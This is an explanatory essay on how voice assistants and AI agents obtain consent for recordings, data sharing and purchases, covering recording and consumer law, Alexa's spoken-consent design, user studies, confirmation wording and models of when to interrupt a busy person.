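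A cook can agree to let a voice assistant in the kitchen record their requests. In a one-party state, that consent may also cover the cook's side conversations if the cook agreed to have them recorded. In California, a visiting friend who does not know that the device is recording has not consented. If the device activates by mistake, perhaps nobody has consented to the recording.

Some states accept an announcement in place of an explicit yes. In Washington, a person can get consent by announcing to everyone in the conversation, in any reasonably effective manner, that they are about to record. They must also record the announcement. An announcement that people couldn't hear over an extractor fan might not count as reasonably effective.

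The law also differs between European countries. Recording someone's private speech without permission can be a crime in Germany. Companies there used to tell callers they were being recorded and treat staying on the line as agreement. BCLP's *Can companies record customer service calls in the EU* advises that this is no longer enough in countries that require consent, and that callers should press a button or otherwise confirm.

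### Evidence from the kitchen

Suppose the cook disputes the charge the next morning. The companies involved would need different evidence for each rule.

| Rule | Evidence a company would need | What the kitchen exchange provides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent, if the company wants to train its model on the recording | A separate request, the information given and a clear reply | Nothing, because the assistant asked only about the flight |
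| Consumer Rights Directive | The cook's explicit acknowledgement of an obligation to pay | A stated price, then "Shall I?", which is doubtful |
| EU payment rules | Two factors and a code tied to 85 euros and the airline, or a valid exemption | An exemption at best |
| E-SIGN | A sound made with intent to sign | A "yeah", if the cook meant it as acceptance |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule, if the offer had come by phone | Disclosure of the cost and the refund rule, and agreement to charge an identified account | The cost and the refund rule, but no mention of which card |
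| All-party recording laws | Consent from everyone in the private conversation | At most the cook's |

A transcript would be weak evidence under most of these rules, because it would not show whether the child was shouting when the assistant stated the price. The audio would be better evidence if the company could lawfully keep it.

### Questions without a ruling

Under settled law, speech can form a contract and express consent to the use of data. It is much less clear how the rules apply when an AI agent stands between the customer and the seller. No court or regulator appears to have decided the following points.

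The biggest open question is whose acknowledgement counts. An airline's website may have a correctly labelled payment button, but the assistant's software presses it. The airline can say that it did everything the Consumer Rights Directive requires, while the cook can reply that they never saw the label and that "Shall I?" did not tell them what it said. The answer may depend on whether the assistant is acting for the cook or for the seller, and a company that earns commission on bookings could be acting partly for each. Payment companies are designing protocols to record what a user told an agent to buy, but such a record does not determine who is legally responsible.

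It is also unclear how the button rule applies to speech. A court could treat the assistant's final question as the button's label, or look at the whole offer. If it followed *Fuhrmann-2* closely, the final question itself would have to mention payment. That would help distracted listeners, who may hear only the end of the offer.

It is also unclear whether a smart speaker in a shared kitchen can count as something only the cook has. Anyone in the room can talk to the speaker, whereas a phone is usually in one person's pocket and locks itself.

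### The listener's attention

Compliance with these rules depends on what the company disclosed, what the customer said or did, and whether the company can prove it, not on how much attention the listener was paying. The law therefore supports only part of the premise that consequential actions need informed authorization, because it often requires companies to inform people but rarely requires them to check that a particular person understood.

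The GDPR requires consent requests to use clear language. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company tests its request on panels of customers and rewrites it until they understand it. This shows that ordinary people can follow the wording, but not that someone cooking dinner heard it over a shouting child. Strong customer authentication requires the payment provider to make the payer "aware" of the amount, but the provider can usually prove only that it presented the figure. Recordings made under the Telemarketing Sales Rule might reveal more, since a judge could hear if the customer was talking to someone else during the part about refunds.

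General contract law sometimes takes more account of what the customer missed. Many American courts will release a person from a contract because of a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. Microphone data could be evidence that it did. But courts apply the doctrine reluctantly, and an 85-euro fare is rarely worth a lawsuit.

EU consumer law mostly assumes that consumers are "reasonably observant", which someone watching a hot pan may not be. It gives extra protection to vulnerable groups, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the definition of vulnerability to people in difficult circumstances. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the circumstances would have to be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The definition might therefore cover a bereaved person, but almost certainly not someone who is just cooking dinner.

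## How to ask for permission by voice

The law rarely requires a company to check that a listener was paying attention, so the cook's protection depends largely on how the assistant words its question and which replies it accepts. Amazon's ride-hailing dialogue is a detailed example of voice-forward consent, a feature added to Alexa in 2021. The feature lets people agree aloud to share personal data with a skill (a program that another company runs inside Alexa) instead of opening an app.

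### The ride-hailing dialogue, line by line

The user opens a skill called Ride Hailer and gives a destination. They hear a greeting in Alexa's voice, but the words come from the ride company.

In the next line, still in Alexa's voice, the ride company asks for the user's name, current location and mobile number so that it can find a ride. This is the only reason the user hears, and it is a fair one for wanting the location but a weaker one for wanting the name.

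Alexa's own operating system then takes over in the same voice. It asks whether the user gives Ride Hailer permission to access the three items, and lists the valid replies as "I approve" and "no". The question leaves out the purpose, and the user has to accept or refuse all three items together.

"I approve" is a good phrase for users to give permission with. Hardly anyone says it to a child or murmurs it to show they are listening, so the system is less likely to mistake other speech for approval. It is also better evidence than "yeah" that the user knew they were being asked for permission, though it doesn't show that they understood the request.

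When the skill then quotes the fifteen-dollar fare and asks whether to book, the user says "Yes". So the user needs a distinctive phrase to share a phone number but only an everyday word to spend money.

Users also hear the price only after they approve sharing their name and phone number. Ride Hailer needs a pick-up point to work out the fare, but it could quote the fare without those two details, so that a user who thinks fifteen dollars is too much could decline before agreeing to share them.

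In the last line, Alexa tells the user that the driver will arrive in ten minutes, without repeating the fare or the destination. If the software had misheard the destination, the user could have caught the error only in the previous line, while also taking in the price.

### Four problems with voice-forward consent

*Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) identifies four problems with this design. The first is time pressure. Alexa stops waiting after eight seconds and asks again, which teaches people to answer quickly. Refusing will probably end the conversation, so someone who has already spent time on the request has a reason to agree rather than start again with another skill.

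One safe feature of the eight-second limit is that silence never counts as consent. If the user says nothing in time, the skill receives the result "NOT_ANSWERED", according to Amazon's *Voice-Forward Consent API Reference*. The limit does more harm to people who answer in time without thinking about the question. A cook who needs ten seconds to turn down the heat and think may say "I approve" just to stop the assistant from asking again.

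The second problem is that users hear too little. The exchange takes about twenty seconds, yet it doesn't tell them who developed the skill. Amazon also relies on the developer to describe accurately what the data is for. Developers can request data about either the Amazon account holder or the person whose voice Alexa recognizes, who could be different people in a shared kitchen. The spoken question doesn't specify which, so even "your name" is ambiguous.

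Third, users could give consent by voice but not withdraw it that way. The older method sent people to a page in the Alexa app that listed each permission, so they saw where they could withdraw it later. Someone who consents aloud never sees that page. Seymour and colleagues expected this to matter more as assistants began to act unprompted, because a skill could keep using old permissions without the user opening it.

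The fourth problem is that Alexa's operating system and the skills sound the same, so a dishonest skill could imitate the official consent question without the user noticing. This would not give the skill access to data stored in the user's Amazon account, but it could persuade the user to say the same information aloud.

The sample dialogue also leaves out a password step. In Amazon's *Tutorial* for developers testing the feature, Alexa asks for permission and then sends a one-time password to the user's phone, and the user has to read the password aloud. This is much stronger evidence of who is speaking than a voice alone. But a cook would have to dry their hands, find the phone and read a text message, which is the kind of interruption that voice-forward consent was supposed to avoid.

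### What Alexa+ does now

Alexa+ handles personal data differently. Outside companies now connect to it through add-ons. According to Amazon's *Permissions* page (last updated July 2026), Alexa+ asks users to open the Alexa app to grant an add-on access to their information, and they can withdraw access on the same page of the app. This largely solves the third problem, but only by moving both granting and withdrawing access to the phone.

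Payment has moved the other way, away from confirmation on a phone. Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, reported in July that Amazon was expanding its payment options. The trade site Forkast describes a checkout inside the conversation that charges a saved payment method, and welcomes the end of the "go to your phone to confirm" step, which it says puts buyers off. If that is right, Alexa+ may send a cook to their phone to share a phone number with an airline but let them pay the airline without touching anything. The ride-hailing dialogue had the same imbalance. One defence is that people grant data access once but may buy things every week, though a single purchase can cost far more than a phone number is worth to most people.

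Amazon does set rules for the conversation itself. Its *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* require that customers always know what they are committing to, with "no hidden costs" and no ambiguous next steps. Its *Policy Requirements* also require that customers understand who built an add-on, which addresses part of the fourth problem. According to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*, Alexa+ confirms the details before it books haircuts and other local services, and it cancels a booking that carries a fee only if the customer agrees.

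These are sensible rules, but a developer can follow them all and still not know whether the customer was listening. Amazon's *MCP Add-on Design Guide* tells developers that customers are often multitasking "in kitchens, living rooms, and cars".

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional safeguard, a four-digit code that the customer says to confirm an order. Someone talking to a child is unlikely to say the code by accident, so it should stop most false approvals from background talk. But a cook who knows the code by heart can still approve an order after missing the refund rule. Another setting, described in Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, accepts orders only from recognized voices, but it doesn't cover digital purchases or anything paid for through Amazon Pay.

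### What eight experts wanted

In 2023, Seymour and colleagues followed up their criticisms with a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in stages and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous comments. They recruited eight people with experience in research, industry and public policy. The experts rated 41 statements about spoken consent from 1 to 5 on how relevant each was, how practical for companies to carry out, and how usable for customers. In the second round, they reconsidered the statements that had divided them most.

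Seven statements scored highly on all three measures:

- The request should include how to withdraw consent.
- It should sound clearly different from third-party skills, for example by using another voice.
- The user should have to make a clear affirmative statement.
- There should be voice commands that revoke a skill's access to personal data.
- The user should hear whether the data will be used to track them.
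- Platforms should require every skill that uses spoken consent to publish a privacy policy.
- Platforms should regularly check that links to those policies still work.

The last two respond to a documented problem. Seymour and colleagues cite researchers who reported 246 skills with problematic data practices to Amazon. A year later, about 40% of those skills still had problems.

The experts disagreed about how much a person should have to listen to. Several pointed out that if a company relies on consent as its legal basis, the law requires many of the disclosures on the list. Reading them all aloud would make the process "unusably verbose", as Seymour and colleagues put it. The most likely solution was a short spoken request backed by a written privacy policy, but it is still unclear how to draw enough attention to a document the listener can't see.

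The experts disagreed about whether a spoken request should name the data controller, the organization legally responsible for the data. People need the name to make a complaint, but one expert doubted that it would mean much to most users and preferred to tell them who would have access to their data. Another thought the name was more useful in writing than in speech.

Some of the experts wanted users to be able to ask how a skill would use their data, but worried that assistants would give wrong answers. Language models answer such questions much more accurately now than in 2023. An assistant that has the fare conditions can probably answer "does my suitcase still go?", though a confident wrong answer would be worse than no answer.

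The experts were also wary of asking people to renew their consent regularly. One expected fatigue and habituation, and another saw no point in annoying the user.

The panel had only eight experts, and the test for agreement was loose, since the middle half of the ratings could span as much as two points on a five-point scale. The experts were also judging requests for data under European law, not purchases. Their advice about a clear affirmative statement still applies to the flight, though, and a bare "yeah" to "Shall I?" would hardly count as one.

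### What 160 users preferred

Ordinary users disagreed with the experts about the voice. For *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 21 Alexa users in the United States. About half did not realize that skills came from other companies. One worried that the system might mishear "no" as "yes", and another said the flow of a conversation made it easy to give away sensitive information.

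The researchers then designed spoken privacy notices for a skill that keeps a to-do list. The notice told the user that the skill was about to request personal information, which would go to outside developers. It began with a tone and lasted about ten seconds. Five features could vary, each in two ways:

- whether the skill needed the information (a phone number for text reminders) or didn't (a home address to "complete the profile")
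- whether the notice asked for permission or only informed the user
- whether it came before the skill requested the information or after the user gave it
- whether it was only spoken or also appeared on the phone
- whether it used Alexa's default voice or a different one

Five choices with two options each make 32 combinations. The researchers dropped eight that asked for permission after the user had already given the information, and four that made the user answer on a screen. They tested the remaining 20 by showing videos of them to 160 people. Each person watched five and rated how much they would like Alexa to adopt each one.

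The table gives average ratings out of 5 for the spoken-only notices. The two designs in each row differ only in the voice.

| Notice | Default voice | Different voice |
|---|---|---|
| Needed information, informs before the request | 4.03 | 2.62 |
| Needed information, asks permission before the request | 3.93 | 3.33 |
| Needed information, informs afterwards | 3.18 | 2.51 |
| Unneeded information, informs before the request | 3.55 | 3.25 |
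| Unneeded information, asks permission before the request | 3.93 | 3.30 |
| Unneeded information, informs afterwards | 2.93 | 2.60 |

The default voice also did better in the four pairs that included a phone notification. In a statistical model of all the ratings, using a different voice reduced the odds of a higher rating by about two-thirds when the skill needed the information and by almost half when it didn't. Giving the notice after the user had shared the information reduced the odds by about half when the skill needed it and by about 70% when it didn't. Adding a phone notification made no clear difference. Asking for permission didn't either, but Sabir and colleagues could not fully separate its effect from that of timing, because a notice can ask for permission only before the user gives the information.

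Perhaps surprisingly, people rated notices as least inconvenient when they came in Alexa's voice, before the request, and waited for an answer. Sixty-three people wanted the notice only the first time they used a skill, while 60 wanted it every time a skill asked for personal information.

The experts may still be right about the voice, because these ratings only measure what participants liked. The participants were watching recordings, with an attention check to make sure they followed them. Sabir and colleagues did not test whether one voice made the notices easier to understand, or whether anyone would have noticed them while cooking. In Colin Cherry's experiments, people who ignored a message in one ear still usually noticed when a woman's voice replaced a man's. A change of voice might therefore alert a distracted cook that something unusual is happening, even if the cook finds the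 new voice unpleasant.

Swapping the two voices might satisfy both groups. In the videos, the skill spoke in Alexa's familiar voice and the platform's notice in a different one, so a stranger seemed to interrupt the conversation. One interviewee suggested giving third-party skills their own voice and keeping Alexa's for Alexa. Seymour and colleagues had warned that people may take each new voice for a separate assistant, but that would be roughly correct for third-party skills.

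### Four ways to confirm

Designers also have to decide what kind of reply the assistant should ask for when it confirms a request.

| Method | In the kitchen | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | The assistant announces "Moving you to the 7:40" and goes ahead unless the cook objects | A wrong time, if the cook is listening | Everything, if the cook isn't |
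| Explicit confirmation | It asks "Shall I?" and waits for a yes | Silence and clear refusals | A yes meant for the child, or from a cook who missed the price |
| Read-back | It repeats the time, price and refund rule before asking | A wrong detail, if the cook is listening | A yes from a cook who has stopped listening |
| Saying a key detail | It asks the cook to state the price or the flight in their reply | A cook who missed that detail | Details the cook did not have to say |

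Implicit confirmation suits actions that are easy to undo, such as setting a timer. It is a poor way to approve purchases, because it treats someone who was busy cooking and didn't hear the prompt as if they had agreed.

Amazon has long advised explicit confirmation for purchases. Its *Build Advanced Alexa Skills* gives the example of a flight-booking skill, which should ask before charging for the ticket. Developers can have the skill confirm each detail as the customer gives it or confirm the whole request once at the end. The first method catches a misheard city immediately, but it adds a step for every detail. A customer who has just said yes to the city, the date and the number of passengers may also say yes to the price automatically.

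A read-back is more informative than "Shall I?", but it works best when the customer made the request. Someone who asks for a flight to Porto will probably notice if the assistant repeats "Bordeaux". The cook didn't ask for anything, so when the assistant repeats the details of its own offer, the cook has nothing to compare them with. Repeating the offer gives the cook a second chance to hear the price but doesn't show whether they heard it.

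The assistant can ask the cook to say a detail of the offer aloud, then check the answer against the offer. This is a short form of the teach-back that some clinics use. Done badly, it would sound like a quiz. "To go ahead, say 'pay 85 euros'" is less patronizing than "How much did I say it was?", but it is weaker evidence that the cook understood, because the cook can copy the phrase without thinking. Even so, a cook who thought the change was free would probably stop before saying the words.

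### What pilots' read-backs show

Air traffic control relies on read-back, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. In a 1993 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kim Cardosi analysed 47 hours of recordings from centres that handle aircraft between airports, and found communication errors in fewer than 1% of messages. Pilots made more mistakes when controllers put more items into one message, and controllers missed some incorrect read-backs.

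That is an impressive record for people who are busy with other things, but it can't be used to estimate how well cooks would do, because pilots train for these exchanges, expect them and use standard phrases. The findings about message length and missed errors are more useful. An assistant should put as few items as possible into one request and check what the cook repeats. Software may do this checking more consistently than a tired controller, provided it transcribes the numbers correctly.

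The 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife shows how a vague acknowledgement can be heard as permission. A KLM co-pilot read back the route his aircraft would fly after departure and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller answered "OK" and told them to stand by, but another radio call partly drowned out the rest of his message. KLM's captain was already accelerating without clearance. The crash, which had several causes, killed 583 people.

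Aviation authorities restricted the word "take-off" to messages that give or cancel permission to take off. Controllers and pilots say "departure" the rest of the time. A voice assistant could also reserve some words for spending money, so that people don't get used to saying yes to them. If it asks "Do you want to pay" only when there is a charge, the wording also warns people that they are about to spend money.

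### Three versions of the flight offer

The original offer has several faults besides its final question. It doesn't specify morning or evening. It also relies on the word "non-refundable", which becomes "refundable" if the cook misses the first syllable. "You can't get the money back" is also risky, because "can't" and "can" sound alike beside a noisy fan. "You lose the money" is safer because missing a single sound doesn't reverse its meaning.

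These three versions correct those faults but put the question, the price and the warning in different orders:

1. "Your flight has changed. Shall I move you to the 7:40 tomorrow evening? It costs 85 euros, and if you cancel, you lose the money."
2. "Your flight has changed. For 85 euros, I can move you to the 7:40 tomorrow evening. If you cancel, you lose the money. Shall I?"
3. "Your flight has changed, and I have a question about it. There's a seat on the 7:40 tomorrow evening. If you take it and then cancel, you lose the money. Do you want to pay 85 euros for it?"

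The first version shows early that the assistant wants an answer. But people tend to reply when they hear a question, so the cook may say "yeah" before hearing the price. A full-duplex model could then act on the cook's answer to an offer it hadn't finished making.

In the second version, the cook can't answer the question before hearing the terms. But the price comes while they may still be turning their attention from the child to the assistant, and they have to remember it through two more sentences. A cook who catches only the final "Shall I?" doesn't hear the price.

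The third version is the best. Its first sentence tells the cook that a question is coming, which reduces the risk that they answer without knowing they were asked. The assistant should then pause, continuing if the cook says "go on" and waiting if they say "not now". The price comes last, inside the question, so even someone who hears only the final sentence knows that saying yes costs 85 euros. This wording would also be the safest if courts apply the EU's rule on payment buttons to speech.

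There is a stronger reason to put the price last, where the cook is most likely to hear it, than to put the refund warning there. A busy listener is more likely to miss a refund rule than a price, but a cook who thinks the change is free has not permitted the charge on any view of consent.

The third version takes about 16 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, compared with about 11 for the others, and longer speech is harder to remember. The pause helps by splitting the offer into two shorter parts. If the airline would also rebook the cook for free, the assistant has to mention that before the price, which adds a few seconds. The ranking is based on experiments about listening in general, so a trial with people who are cooking could overturn it.

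For 85 euros, a clear "yes" to the third version is probably enough, especially if the assistant then announces the payment and waits a few seconds before making it. For an 8,500-euro family holiday, the assistant should also ask the cook to say the amount.

### When "look at your phone" doesn't help

For many people, the simplest remedy is to send the offer to a screen. Someone who is cooking can then read it twice and tap a button when the pan is off the heat. But this only works if they can see and touch the screen.

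Many blind people use phones very well with a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud. If a voice assistant tells them to look at their phone, they have to find it, open the app and move through its buttons to hear another spoken message. This can still be an improvement, because a screen reader lets them go back over a sentence or hear a word spelled out, but it depends on the developer having labelled the buttons properly. The phone may also read a one-time password aloud to everyone in the room unless the user has headphones.

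People who are paralysed or have a severe tremor may rely mainly on voice to use any device. Some can operate a phone by voice or with an eye tracker, but others would have to ask a carer to press the button, and perhaps reveal what they were buying, to do something a non-disabled customer does alone. Amazon's principle that customers should be able to finish a task without being redirected to an app is valuable for them, but the Alexa+ permission step works against it.

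These customers need a spoken process that is as good as the on-screen one. Before they answer, they should be able to ask the assistant to repeat the whole offer or only the price, explain the refund rule, or slow down. Many experienced screen-reader users listen to speech much faster than other people do, so they may also want to ask for faster speech.

The eight-second limit is particularly hard on people who speak slowly or need time to form a word. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines generally require websites to let users turn off, adjust or extend a time limit. The same rule would suit consent questions, and an assistant can safely wait longer because it does nothing until it has an answer.

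Confirmation by voice can exclude people. Someone whose speech the software often mishears may fail a voice match or struggle to say "pay 85 euros" clearly enough for the software. A physical switch, a braille display or a typed reply would serve some of them better. The customer should choose the method in advance, because an assistant can't tell from a long silence whether a person is busy, hasn't heard the question or is still trying to answer.

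## When to ask now and when to wait

An assistant has to choose when to ask a question as well as how to word it. If it asks someone to approve a flight booking while they are frying onions, it gets a quick answer that may mean little. Waiting until they have finished cooking gets a better answer, but the seat may be gone by then. Computer scientists have studied this kind of choice since the 1990s, at first to decide when office software should interrupt people about email.

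### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, then:

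expected value of an option = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

Acting is the best option when the user wants the help and the worst when they don't. Asking takes a little time either way, but it is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment. So the program should have two thresholds for p, the probability that the user wants the help. It should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

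Suppose moving the flight leaves a traveller who wants the change 40 euros better off, after paying for it, and leaves one who doesn't 85 euros worse off. If the assistant could only move the flight or do nothing, it should move it when p, the probability that the traveller wants the change, is above 68%. At 68%, the expected gain (0.68 × 40) equals the expected loss (0.32 × 85).

The thresholds change with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when someone is absorbed in another task, so the program should be more certain that the action is wanted before it acts. But someone in a rush loses more if help they want doesn't come, so the program should act with less certainty. A cook may be both absorbed and in a rush, and the model can't be used to determine which matters more without estimates of both harms.

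LookOut's voice mode accepted answers such as "yeah", "sure" and "do it". A careless "yeah" did little harm, because it only created an appointment that the user could edit before saving. If the user didn't answer, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The character waited longer if the user probably wanted help or if it heard them say "hmm", which suits slow speakers better than a fixed eight-second limit.

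*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's model doesn't account for an answer that comes late or never. That hardly matters for a calendar entry, but choosing between acting and asking is harder when a delay can make the outcome worse.

In another paper first published in 1999, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, put a price on delay. Their software estimated what a user was doing from the calendar, the time of day, the sounds in the office and the program in use. It then compared two costs:

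net value of interrupting now = cost of the delay it avoids − cost of the interruption

How much time an interruption saves depends on when the person would have seen the message anyway. If the cook always checks their phone after serving dinner, and dinner is ten minutes away, interrupting now saves only ten minutes. That is worth very little unless the fare is about to rise.

### Waiting up to a deadline

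Bounded deferral is a policy of holding a message until the person is free, but only up to a fixed deadline. If the person is still busy at the deadline, the software interrupts them.

Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to set the deadline. If the person becomes free in time, the only cost is the delay. If they don't, the cost is the full delay plus the interruption. So for a deadline t:

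expected cost = (chance of still being busy at t) × (cost of interrupting + cost of delay up to t) + (expected cost of delay if the person becomes free before t)

The result is simpler if a busy person is equally likely to become free in any given minute, however long they have been busy. It is then worth waiting another minute as long as:

cost of that minute's delay < chance of becoming free in that minute × cost of interrupting

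The best policy depends on how the loss from delay grows. If the loss always stays below this limit, the software should wait until the person is free, however long that takes. If it is always above the limit, the software should interrupt at once. The loss may also start low and then jump, as it would if the fare went up at eight o'clock. In that case, the software should usually wait until just before the jump, unless the person is so likely to be free by then that no deadline is needed.

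The assumption that a busy person is equally likely to become free at any time fits office workers better than cooks. Someone who has been frying onions for nine minutes is probably nearly done. Achlioptas and Horvitz were working on versions that account for how long a person has been busy, and an assistant running the kitchen timer could estimate fairly well when the cook will be free.

Office workers usually become free quickly. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied 113 Microsoft employees who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on computer activity and whether a microphone detected conversation nearby. Over three working days, the researchers recorded 4,803 busy spells averaging 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes.

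The study also covered a week of email for two employees. If the software had alerted them to every message as soon as it arrived, one would have received 20 alerts while busy and the other 80. Allowing a delay of up to four minutes would have cut the first employee's total to 4 and the second's to 0.

These results show that a short wait can avoid most interruptions at a desk, but they can't be used to set a limit on how long to wait in a kitchen. A cook may be busy for half an hour without a break. Drivers' reactions stayed slow for up to 27 seconds after a voice task, so a cook may also need another half a minute after finishing.

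### How much a better answer is worth

These models assign a higher penalty to interrupting a busy person because it disturbs them. They don't account for the cook's answer also being less reliable if the system asks now. Including this makes the case for waiting much stronger.

Suppose the cook has just said a hurried "yeah" to the flight. The four numbers in this example are invented. The gain is still 40 euros and the loss is still 85. A hurried yes reflects a real wish 75% of the time. If the assistant waits and asks again when the cook can listen, it does what the cook wants 97% of the time.

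acting now = 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 85 = 8.75 euros

waiting = 0.75 × 0.97 × 40 − 0.25 × 0.03 × 85 = 28.46 euros, minus the cost of delay

Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than about 19.70 euros. Out of 1,000 cooks who say a hurried yes, 250 don't want the change. If the assistant acts at once, it charges all 250 of them, but if it waits and asks again, it charges about 8 of them. Waiting also means that about 23 of the 750 cooks who do want the change don't get it, because the assistant gets their second answer wrong.

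The rule in the argument for caution was to wait whenever waiting costs less than the expected cost of an error. That would put the limit at 21.25 euros (a quarter of 85). The fuller calculation gives a slightly lower limit because the second answer can also be wrong.

Waiting has almost no advantage if the booking is refundable. If a mistake costs only 5 euros in fees and bother, acting now is worth 28.75 euros and waiting is worth 29.06, about 31 cents more. The annoyance to the cook of answering the same question twice probably outweighs that gain, so acting now is usually better.

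The table shows how large the loss from waiting can be before acting now becomes the better choice. A negative number means that acting now is better even if waiting causes no loss.

| Chance that the hurried yes is real | Mistake costs 85 euros | Mistake costs 5 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19.71 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 7.17 | −0.60 |
| 95% | 2.98 | −0.90 |
| 99% | −0.36 | −1.14 |

An assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of how reliable a hurried yes is. It can make a refundable booking at almost any plausible reliability, but it should wait on a non-refundable one unless the yes is very reliable or the delay is expensive. A reply like "yeah, 85's fine, I know I can't get it back" might justify using the 99% row, in which case the assistant should book the seat straight away.

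Someone else might take the seat before the cook is free, and the 28.46 euros would then be lost. If the chance of that is 10%, waiting costs 2.85 euros on average, well under the limit. Acting on the hurried yes is the better bet only if the chance is above 69%.

Horvitz's two thresholds reappear when the assistant can act now, ask later or drop the matter. If the delay and bother of asking later are valued at 5 euros, the assistant should drop the offer when the chance that the cook wants it is below about 18%, and act at once when it is above about 93%. If the cook's yes puts that chance at 75%, the assistant should ask again later.

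The same figures can set the deadline for bounded deferral. Interrupting a busy cook now costs 19.70 euros in lost reliability, not counting the annoyance. If the cook has a roughly one-in-ten chance of becoming free each minute, and so will be busy for another ten minutes on average, the assistant should keep waiting as long as delay costs less than about 1.97 euros a minute. For the refundable booking, the limit is about 3 cents a minute.

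These calculations estimate what the cook wants, which is different from what the cook has permitted. An assistant might be 95% sure, from past trips alone, that the traveller would want the 7:40. By Horvitz's reasoning, it could then buy the seat without asking, but it would be spending the traveller's money without authorization. For purchases, the calculation should decide when to ask and how sure a yes has to be, but the assistant should still need a yes before it buys.

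### Good moments at a desk, at home and in a car

An assistant that waits for a better moment to ask has to recognize one. Most of the evidence comes from people working at computers, who find interruptions easier to deal with between steps of a task than during a step. Bailey and Konstan's (2006) explanation is that a person who has finished one task has freed up the mental resources it needed and has not yet committed them to the next.

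In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters by showing people news alerts during editing, searching and media tasks. They divided each task into steps, using a technique from research on how people perceive events, and predicted the best and worst moments to interrupt. Alerts at the predicted best moments caused less annoyance, frustration and time pressure.

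The researchers had chosen those moments by hand. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2008) describes software built to find them. It detected breaks reasonably well but had trouble telling small breaks from large ones. People were less frustrated and reacted to notifications faster when the software held them until a break than when it delivered them immediately.

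Iqbal and Bailey also found that the right kind of break depends on how relevant the message is, so it matters whether an assistant can tell small breaks from large ones. A reminder about the oven could fit into a small gap in cooking, such as the moment after the cook puts down the knife. The flight offer is unrelated to dinner and takes more thought, so it probably needs a longer break. An assistant that treated every short pause as free time would ask about the flight too early.

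The study closest to the kitchen example is *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put home-made smart speakers in 20 shared dormitory rooms in South Korea for a week. The speakers asked the 40 residents, "Is now a good time to talk?" and then what they were doing. The researchers had told the residents to imagine a conversation that needed a decision, such as ordering groceries or booking a film, so the residents were judging whether it was a good time for something like the flight offer.

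The residents gave 3,500 usable answers, and 53% were yes. The share varied widely with what people were doing.

| Situation | Said it was a good time |
|---|---|
| Coming back into the room | 96% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Doing chores | 85% |
| Moving from one activity to another | 82% |
| Eating | 60% |
| Talking face to face | 40% |
| Leaving the room | 35% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
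| Asleep | 4% |

People said yes much more often at breaks between activities. When the speaker asked at random times, people who were studying said yes 18% of the time, compared with 73% when it asked people who were just about to start studying.

Finding those breaks automatically was harder. A camera in each speaker compared two blurred photos taken three seconds apart, and the speaker asked its question if enough of the picture had changed. People said yes to 60% of these questions and to 51% of those asked at random, a small gain for a system that needs a camera in the bedroom. The detector treated someone rushing out to class the same as someone coming home, and it also reacted to people stretching in their chairs. The much higher figures for arrivals and changes of activity appeared only after the researchers sorted the movements using residents' accounts of what they were doing.

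The study has no figure for cooking because the dormitory kitchens were outside the rooms. Cooking is similar to a chore, which suggests many cooks would say yes. But the cook in the flight example is also talking to a child, and people in conversation were much less willing. Some residents also said no because they did not want to disturb their roommate.

A yes to "Is now a good time?" shows that someone is willing to talk, but Cha and colleagues did not test how well people would have understood an offer. Someone folding laundry may be happy to chat and still miss a refund rule. This gap between willingness and understanding is more serious in a car. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2019) warn in *Predicting Opportune Moments for In-vehicle Proactive Speech Services* that drivers may feel available when it isn't safe, because they tend to overestimate their own ability. Drivers who talked to Gemini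 Live also rated the effort as very low while missing more signals than usual. A car assistant should therefore consider the traffic and the road as well as the driver's answer, and a purchase can nearly always wait until the car is parked.

People also differ in how much interruptions bother them. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes research by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some phone users didn't mind interruptions at work and others found them very disruptive. The survey concludes that software needs a separate model for each person. A shared kitchen speaker would therefore need one for each member of the household.

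### Agents that decide when to ask

AI agents have complicated the problem because a single task can now produce many questions. Booking a family holiday might involve choices about dates, seats, hotels and insurance before the final payment.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. Checking every step is tedious, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The researchers interviewed eight people and found that they commonly started at the first step to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers' model uses this routine to place checks where they minimize the task's expected total time.

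Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people each try two ways of supervising agents, with checks along the way or with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. The participants were watching a screen and had nothing else to do, so the result is better evidence for spreading checks through a task than for asking someone to check while they are cooking. The agents that Zhou and colleagues had in mind also failed most of their longer tasks, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

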